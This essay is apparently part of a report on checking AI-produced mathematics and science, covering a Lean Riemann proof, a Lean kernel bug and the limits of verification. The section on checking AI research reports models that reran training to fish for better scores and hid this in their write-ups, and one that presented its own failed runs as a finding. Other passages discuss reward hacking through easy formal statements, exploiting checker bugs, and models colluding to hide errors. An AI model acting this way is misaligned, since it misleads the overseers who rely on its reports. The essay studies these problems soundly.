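Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The first version had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and that inequality from thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader who finishes it will know why the Riemann hypothesis follows from these thirteen statements, but not why all thirteen are true. The Lean proof can fill that gap only after someone matches each hypothesis,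 as Rubinstein words it, to something in the Lean code.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the proof that has about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. Rubinstein and Sutherland both checked it, and in Rubinstein's run all six kernels accepted it. Most of the original lines were evidently unnecessary. The shorter proof still isn't easy to follow, and the edition Sernau released for readers is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

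### A human proof released on the same day

Alpöge's announcement prompted the release of another proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for about twelve years on a 940-page manuscript, which his former adviser at Stanford, Brian Conrad, had been studying for months. Vakil (2026) posted the draft in *Hurried Announcement* on 20 November, about a year earlier than planned, and wrote that it was "so far looking good".

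About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a possible error in a key calculation and an invalid inference. The part that should reach the final conclusion contained only placeholder text. Masullo said the draft was not ready to circulate and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said major revisions were under way.

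Comparing a finished proof with an unfinished one is not a fair contest, but it shows how little a reader can infer from months of expert attention to a very long argument. Conrad understood far more of Masullo's manuscript than anyone understood of Alpöge's files, yet after one day people had much better grounds for believing Alpöge's result. Masullo's draft has the advantage that people can discuss and repair it. When a reader reports a bad inference on a particular page, Masullo and Conrad can check that page and judge whether the report is right, even if an AI found the problem.

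### Reading the formal statement

No checker can confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes up one line of code. In ordinary notation, it is:

For every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and
- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition on −2(n + 1) excludes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has a value in Lean but not in ordinary mathematics. Close to 1, the function behaves like 1/(s − 1), which grows without limit. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0. Mathlib's construction of the zeta function happens to give it the value (γ − log 4π)/2 at 1, or about −0.977, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

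If this by-product had been 0 and the statement had not excluded s = 1, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first formal version, by David Loeffler, left out the condition, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. Because the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference, and the version without it has since been proved equivalent in Lean to the version with it.

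A false formal statement at least has no valid proof. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and all n ≥ 3. It looks right, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it.

A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof passes every check. If a mistake in Mathlib's definition had produced a zeta function with no zeros, the formal Riemann hypothesis would be trivial to prove. The best protection is to use the same definition to prove other theorems. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, built the theory of the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. They would probably have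 got stuck if the definition had been badly wrong.

It also helps that Loeffler and Stoll wrote the statement long before Alpöge had a proof. When one AI writes both the statement and the proof, it can succeed by making the statement easy, much as a model being trained to factor 2^67 − 1 could earn its reward by answering 1 × the number itself. The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions were written for the release, so they needed closer checking than the one from Mathlib. One says that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Without "strictly", it would be false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0.

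For other theorems, the definitions alone are a lot to read. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These define most of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

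The proof is evidence against only some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no valid proof could exist. But a definition loose enough to admit many more groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof would not be evidence against that mistake.

### Can people trust the kernel?

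Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one contradiction can be used to prove anything. In July 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have a bug that let it accept a contradiction. Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no unfinished steps.

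de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes what followed. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers, led by Leonardo de Moura, pushed a fix within an hour. They later added tests for the bug, and an OpenAI system that specialises in security helped them find other mistakes in the kernel, which they also fixed.

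The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed in the newest one. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

This case complicates the argument for using several checkers. If mistakes are accidental and two unrelated programs each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, it is reasonable to expect both to accept the same bad proof only once in a million. But an AI can search specifically for a bad proof that both programs will accept. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Even so, developers who use Lean to reward a model during training should expect the training to favour any such exploit the model finds.

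The strongest protection is to prove that a checker cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and such a proof for it, under heavy supervision from Breitner. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in the compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

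People still have to trust some assumptions and software. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is somewhat circular. But for a kernel bug to undermine the Riemann result, a flawed proof would have to pass Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers by different programmers, which seems extremely unlikely. The July bug gives little reason to doubt this result, though it is a good reason to run several up-to-date checkers on any important proof.

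### When the written proof is a different proof

Alpöge released no paper, so nobody could mistake a check of the Lean code for a check of a written argument. Many AI results come with both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how the two can differ. In one test, they started from a true claim:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

Their written proof was deliberately wrong. It factored the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the left-hand side is 1 and this product is −1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative when x ≥ −1. Lean accepted the proof. The claim is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

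Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper showing that solutions to the equations can break down in finite time, along with a formal proof in Lean, which Cook (2026) considered the neglected part of the news in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof adds up a different series. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a term involving pressure with a single quantity, while the Lean code needs a second quantity as well and reaches its bound by a different argument.

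These differences do not cast doubt on the main theorem, because the Lean proof never uses the paper's version of either result. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other, since Lean has checked a different argument, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. This matters most to people who want to learn from the paper's proof or build on it. A mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative lemma elsewhere is relying on a result that nobody has checked in Lean.

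They also prove that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully into a formal language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The theorem covers every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary research papers go wrong. Small audits are more informative. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

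### What a reader can skip

A person who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true no longer has to understand Claude, the argument, or concepts such as theta lifts that appear only in the argument.

People still have to understand the statement, including every concept in it, or trust someone who does. For the Riemann hypothesis, that means understanding complex numbers, the zeta function and what it means for that function to be zero, which many mathematics students learn. Understanding the Hodge conjecture takes much more background. When Buzzard wrote his post, a proposed formal version depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because the library lacked some of the necessary definitions. If an AI proved that version, several kernels could probably confirm the proof within hours, but people would have to study those definitions before they could say that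 the formal statement was the Hodge conjecture.

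## How are AI results checked where there is no proof?

Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof because they agree on the axioms. The natural sciences have no agreed set, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, and even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. Scientists therefore have to check most claims by running or measuring something, or by repeating what someone else did. Some of these checks take no insight, while others need an expert. Some claims can't be checked by any experiment people are able to do.

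### Answers that confirm themselves

In October 2026 Claude solved a historical puzzle about elliptic curves, the equations behind many digital signatures. The US standards institute NIST published a set of these curves in 2000. A standard procedure scrambles a 160-bit "seed" to produce one constant in each curve. This stops a designer from picking the constant directly, but a designer who can try an enormous number of seeds might find one that gives a curve with a secret weakness. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it of doing this.

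According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation for the ECDSA curve seeds was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had made them by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People had searched for the phrase without success. Claude worked out in less than half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.

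Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how he checked this before paying out a bounty he had announced three years earlier. He wrote his own program, which works like this:

1. Start the generator, drand48, with the time in seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. Take its output 20 bytes at a time, and treat each block as a candidate seed.
3. Throw away candidates that don't give a valid curve.

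If the program starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the curve P-256. Starting from other times in 1997 and 1998 gives the seeds of P-192, P-224, P-384 and P-521.

This can't be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 candidates for each second come to less than a trillion seeds. There are about 10^48 possible seeds, so the chance that one of these candidates matches the published seed by luck is below one in 10^36. Running the program is about as good a check as multiplying Cole's factors, and people can do it without knowing any cryptography or how Claude found the answer.

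The program produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones. Running the program also doesn't show that the curves are safe. To address their safety, Valsorda counts the choices the NSA could have had. Even if the NSA could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had only about 2^30 options. A technique that two cryptographers had suggested for planting a weakness would have exploited about 2^70, a trillion times as many. A reader has to understand what such an attack involves to see why the smaller number is reassuring.

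### Predictions tested blind

Claude's answer was easy to confirm because the seeds were already public. When nobody knows the answer yet, scientists can ask for a prediction and then measure. The best-known test of this kind for AI is in protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested predictions every two years:

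1. The organisers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or soon will, but have not made public.
2. They release only the sequence of amino acids.
3. Teams submit predicted shapes before a deadline.
4. Assessors who don't know which team made which prediction compare each one with the measured shape.

The main score comes from laying the predicted shape over the measured one. It averages the percentages of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. The assessors didn't have to know how AlphaFold 2 worked or why a protein folds as it does.

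Keeping the test blind matters. Cornelio and colleagues recall that in 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed to have confirmed an effect of gravity on starlight that Einstein's theory predicts. Theorists expected a shift equivalent to about 20 kilometres per second for the star Sirius B, and Adams, who knew this, measured about the same. The real figure is about 80. His measurement was wrong and happened to match a prediction based on wrong assumptions.

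Even a blind test only measures accuracy on the task being tested. CASP's 2020 results were about the shapes of proteins, but drug developers also want to know where a small molecule will attach to a protein, which the later AlphaFold 3 also predicts. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites an analysis of 74 structures of G-protein-coupled receptors, a family of proteins that many drugs target. The analysis found that AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape of the receptors right but often put the small molecule in the wrong place. Mo also cites evidence that predictions can contain errors even where the model's confidence score is high. AlphaFold has predicted some 200 million structures, far more than laboratories could measure, so users of most of them rely on its record with other proteins.

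### What 1,000 correct predictions show

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer in a fraction p of cases. If testers pick 1,000 cases at random, the chance that it gets all of them right is

(1 − p)^1000.

A model that is wrong 0.3% of the time or more would have at most about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 cases. If a model does get a perfect score, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. That is a strong result, but it only applies to further cases drawn in the same way as the first 1,000.

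An invented example shows why. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Two models predict how fast the reaction goes at a temperature of T degrees Celsius, compared with its speed at 20 degrees:

- Model A: 2^((T − 20)/10)
- Model B: 2^((T − 20)/10) ÷ (1 + 2^(T − 50))

In model A, heat speeds up the reaction by making molecules move faster, and the reaction rate doubles with every ten-degree rise. Model B is the same, except that the enzyme loses its shape at around 50 degrees and stops working.

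| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 °C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 40 °C | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 50 °C | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 60 °C | 16.00 | 0.02 |

Now suppose researchers test both models on 1,000 measurements, at temperatures picked at random between 10 and 40 degrees. The models' predictions differ by less than 0.1% over that range, so measurements accurate to 1% can't distinguish them. Both models pass every test, and the 0.3% limit applies to both. But at 60 degrees, their predictions differ by a factor of about 1,000. A million tests between 10 and 40 degrees would lower the limit to 0.0003% but still give no information about what happens at 60.

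The same 1,000 successes also support two different explanations, at least one of which is wrong, so a successful prediction does not show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. The successes are evidence only against explanations that led to different predictions. A single measurement at 60 degrees would distinguish model A from model B, but somebody has to think of taking it, and that requires understanding what the two explanations imply about a hot enzyme.

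An explanation written by a language model needs particular care. Cornelio and colleagues note that models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect steps, and that training which rewards only the final answer doesn't check the steps. They also describe a partial remedy for formulas, AI-Descartes, which generates formulas that fit the data and then uses a theorem prover to test whether each one follows from established theory. So far it works only for certain kinds of problems in the physical sciences, and it is little help when scientists want to test the established theory itself.

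### Real findings with unknown meaning

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. A biologist can confirm with little insight that the system exists, by looking up the same sequences in the same databases. But as of early October nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

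The resemblance to CRISPR is a clue, but following it up could take a long time. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's odd repeated sequences in 1987, and no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. To find out what the new system does, biologists will have to make the enzymes and try them on likely targets. A failed experiment doesn't rule out much, unlike the program for the elliptic-curve seeds, because the biologists may have chosen the wrong target.

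The databases can't show who deserves the credit either. CNN quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. Who deserves the credit doesn't affect whether the enzymes exist, but it matters a lot if the discovery is used as evidence of what AI can do alone.

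Even confirming that a reported material exists can be hard. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose developers reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified what it made. The robots had produced powder, but deciding which compound it was took expert judgement.

### Claims that no available experiment settles

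A claim about causes can be wrong even when every prediction based on it is right. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on the records of pneumonia patients and found, correctly, that those with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A blind test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. But a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people and sent these patients home would have killed some of them. A reliable test of the causal claim would assign patients at random to intensive care or to home, which no hospital would do.

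Rare outcomes are also hard to check because they require so many tests. By the formula above, it takes about three million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in a million uses. That may be possible if each test is an hour in a simulator, but if each test is a patient or a flight, there won't be enough evidence until the product is in wide use. Outcomes in the distant future are even harder to check. Nobody can wait 10,000 years to see whether a store for nuclear waste holds, so engineers have to rely on models of rock and water that they can test only over much shorter periods.

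The choices a researcher makes during a long analysis leave even less to test. Suppose a method has no effect, but random variation gives it a 5% chance of looking better than the alternative in any one run. Someone who runs it 20 times and reports only the best result has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. The reported number matches the data from that run, but it is misleading because the paper leaves out the other 19 runs.

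### Checking research done by AI

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. It then compared the results with a human invention from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved about 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

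Both models reported improvements that were partly or wholly due to luck. They had rerun nearly identical training until random variation gave a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed. Owen and Bye conclude that people would need to check all of an AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

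Epoch could catch the inflated scores without insight by running the final method several more times and counting every run. But repetition only removes the effect of luck. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports another test, in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would give about 22% again. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to ask why the runs failed and know that the limit could be the reason.

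That experiment was part of a larger attempt to automate Epoch's own work. In October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks, and people graded the results against the standard for an Epoch employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but none of the six models tested met the full standard on any task. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, which mostly consist of questions with checkable answers.

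These results come from one small organisation grading its own kind of work, and the scores are rising quickly. Grading is the more lasting difficulty. Epoch's staff could do it because they do these tasks every week and know what a good result looks like. They couldn't easily have left it to the models, which rated their own output above better work by people. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly warns against trusting an automated reviewer on its own.

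Reviewers do better when they can see how the AI worked. Mo describes a study of two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which run a project from idea to finished paper. The systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and picked their best results afterwards. Someone reading only the systems' papers could easily miss these faults, and the researchers needed the code and logs to detect them.

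Most developers don't publish enough for others to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Valsorda could rerun a procedure from 1997 because Claude had recovered the exact times that started it. Without the random seeds, a reader often can't exactly repeat even a recent AI experiment. The survey also found that 38% of systems reported a method for checking that a result was new, though this figure is less reliable because its two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about what had been released.

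Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. In seven, the loop only reran things mechanically. Only one system's loop included outside validation of the results, and that system predates language-model agents.

Mo proposes keeping complete records automatically, and argues that they can partly replace the ways scientists hold each other to account, since an AI agent has no reputation to lose. Records would have exposed the reruns in Epoch's test. They help less when an agent has tried 10,000 configurations overnight, because somebody still has to find the few decisions that matter.

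### The argument from the history of science

As a reason for optimism, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, points out that science has always faced much the same problem as scalable oversight, and that society still keeps converging on truths nobody knew beforehand. The most obvious way to check an idea is by its outcomes. People can see whether it solves a practical problem or predicts experiments correctly, even if they didn't know the answer in advance.

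This is convincing for the elliptic-curve seeds and for protein shapes, where outcomes are quick and clear. It is less convincing where outcomes are slow. For decades after Adams's mistake about Sirius B, critics cited his result as evidence against Einstein, until better measurements corrected it. Mo notes that when researchers repeated a large set of psychology studies in 2015, only 36% gave statistically significant results again. The outcomes exposed the problem, but by then other scientists had been building on those studies. An organisation that has to decide this month whether to rely on an AI's result can't wait for later research to correct it.

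Hubinger doesn't claim that outcomes are enough, since some fields, such as philosophy, make progress without experiments. He is sceptical of peer review because researchers learn to produce what reviewers reward, and he gives much of the credit to scientists who work on a problem in good faith for a long time and share what they find. A reviewer can't assume that AIs will show the good faith that human science depends on. Fable 5 and Sol knew that their reruns would inflate their scores and did them anyway.

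He is more hopeful about markets, which can reward a good idea before its outcome is known. Investors pay for a promising drug years before the trials end, and developers could similarly reward a model for ideas that change well-founded forecasts. But the forecasts are well-founded only if enough of them are eventually checked against outcomes. Forecasters can build a track record on next year's drug trials, but not on the state of nuclear waste in 10,000 years.

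## Is a result that nobody understands still a scientific achievement?

By late November 2026, mathematicians had excellent grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could explain the whole proof. Whether this counts as a scientific achievement depends on what science is for. Some people think science aims at understanding, so a correct result that nobody can explain is only a starting point. Others think it aims at truth, prediction and control, so a correct result is already an achievement, and understanding it is welcome but not required.

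### Science as understanding

The geometer William Thurston gave the best-known statement of the first view in mathematics in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. He wrote that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want the list. He also listed several ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed and the best straight-line approximation near a point; a student could memorise the formal definition and miss all of these.

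In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that natural scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One test of intelligibility is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. A program that outputs the correct pressure at every temperature doesn't give its user this ability.

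Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, take a similar view of AlphaFold because it doesn't show why a protein folds as it does. They argue that even an oracle that always predicted correctly would not be doing science.

Heidari and Mohseni turn this view into a way of keeping records. A verified finding is one that people have checked by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and challenge. Heidari and Mohseni count a verified finding only as potential progress until people understand it.

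In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to the Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (第一财经, 2026), the medallists describe solving problems as a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, and warn that AI companies are turning this proxy into a target. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days.

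### Science as truth, prediction and control

The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. People can know something because a reliable source told them, so on this account a correct result from a reliable AI could be progress even if nobody can explain it. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 for judging models mainly by how well they predict new data, rather than by how easy they are to interpret.

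Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends AI mathematics in one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees with the medallists that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. He argues that if mathematics also has value in discovering what is true, people should welcome machines that discover and confirm useful truths. He compares the change to satellite navigation, which made it easy to find one's longitude, a major scientific problem for centuries.

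Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that if society cared only about truth, it would have to divide its mathematics budget among people, computer models and even planks of wood according to how much truth each could produce. He rejects this because he considers mathematics a human practice by definition. But that definition won't persuade someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

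The two sides disagree less about medicine than about mathematics. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that this was reasonable. Results in pure mathematics often have no comparable practical use, so understanding makes up much more of their benefit.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a version of this dispute fifty years ago. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a shared border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. Their argument works like this:

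1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. That map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of nearly 2,000.
3. For each arrangement on the list, a computer confirmed that a map containing it needs only four colours if all smaller maps do.
4. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't exist.

People could follow this strategy, but nobody could check all of the third step by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, he wrote, mathematicians could survey a proof, reading through it and confirming each step. To accept the four-colour theorem, they had to trust that a machine had worked properly, which is a fact about the physical world. He concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment.

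Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, and that an argument can be a proof whether or not they can survey it. He thought computers had changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko about the experimental element but argued that it was not new. Anyone who relies on a long calculation, including one done by hand, has to assume that whoever did it was reliable.

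The later history supports Detlefsen and Luker. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the second step, which people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. The computer's part of the proof was no worse than the human part as evidence that the theorem is true.

But Thurston thought the controversy came from "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) similarly observes that mathematicians didn't consider the matter finished even though the proof was correct. In 1996 Neil Robertson and colleagues announced a proof with only 633 arrangements, which also gave a faster method of colouring maps. This proof still needs a computer, and nobody has found a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

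According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the 1976 proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. After Alpöge released the Riemann proof, readers had to work out even its strategy.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. He called it essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature they are.

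Opacity can therefore change. Alpöge's original proof is so long that it may be essentially opaque to any individual. The later 76,000-line version probably isn't, since someone reading one line per second could finish it in about 21 hours.

A person can follow every step of a proof without understanding why it works, and can grasp its main idea without knowing every step. Making a proof transparent helps people check the result, but they need more than that to explain it or adapt it to another problem.

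### Extending a result to new cases

Besides confirming that a result is true, the most obvious use of understanding it is to derive further results, though some of these require only that the original result be true. In 1976 Gary Miller found a quick test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. With a later refinement by Eric Bach, the test needs at most about 106,000 short calculations for a 100-digit number. Alpöge's release makes the guarantee unconditional, and people can rely on the test without understanding the proof. The practical gain is small because mathematicians already had other guaranteed tests, but they had also proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis.

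*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) therefore understates the value of such proofs when it says that a machine-verified proof transmits only one bit, verified or not verified. One bit can settle a lot if other work depends on it. The files also contain more than that, as Rubinstein showed when he used them to write his guide.

Reusing a method is harder. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true and understanding the proof. It argues that methods spread only through people who understand them, so nobody can apply the long chains of theta lifts to another problem until someone understands why they work. Three days after the Lean community certified the proof, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a large online collaboration, partly to write a proof that people can read.

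The argument about minds seems too strong if it means human minds, because Claude helped find the method and could presumably try it on another problem even if no person understood it. An AI might also explain the method to people. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response to the medallists, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) replies that it makes no such assumption and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before accepting a result. In August, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) judged AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because the texts often lacked an overview or a clear connection to earlier work.

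### Catching errors that checks miss

Thurston thought people were poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but good at noticing where an argument might be weak. He illustrated this with Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), answered that only the details could settle the matter, and that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof did have a serious gap, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor's help in 1994. The experts' understanding had led them to the right view of the theorem but had not exposed the gap.

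Lean now does this detailed checking better than any referee, so understanding matters most for the errors that Lean can't catch. Some of these errors are in formal statements, and others are in experiments, such as the limit on output length that spoiled Epoch's test.

Understanding can also help people replace a wrong theory that makes good predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, give the example of astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and could improve inaccurate predictions by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither this model nor the Sun-centred one was clearly more accurate, and that the Sun-centred model won because it was simpler. They worry that AI could produce the equivalent of epicycles in many fields. But evidence also favoured the Sun-centred model. Galileo saw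 Venus go through phases that the old arrangement couldn't produce, and Kepler predicted the planets' positions much better than earlier tables had, though he needed a new theory, his own version of the Sun-centred model, to do it.

An AI could catch many of these errors too. Another model could easily have questioned the limit in Epoch's test. Heidari and Mohseni object that people also need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems they are checking. A group of models might share a mistake, or might deliberately leave one unreported. This seems to be the strongest practical reason for people to understand AI-produced science, though Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would be weaker if people could verify that the systems were reliable and pursued human goals.

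### Choosing the next question

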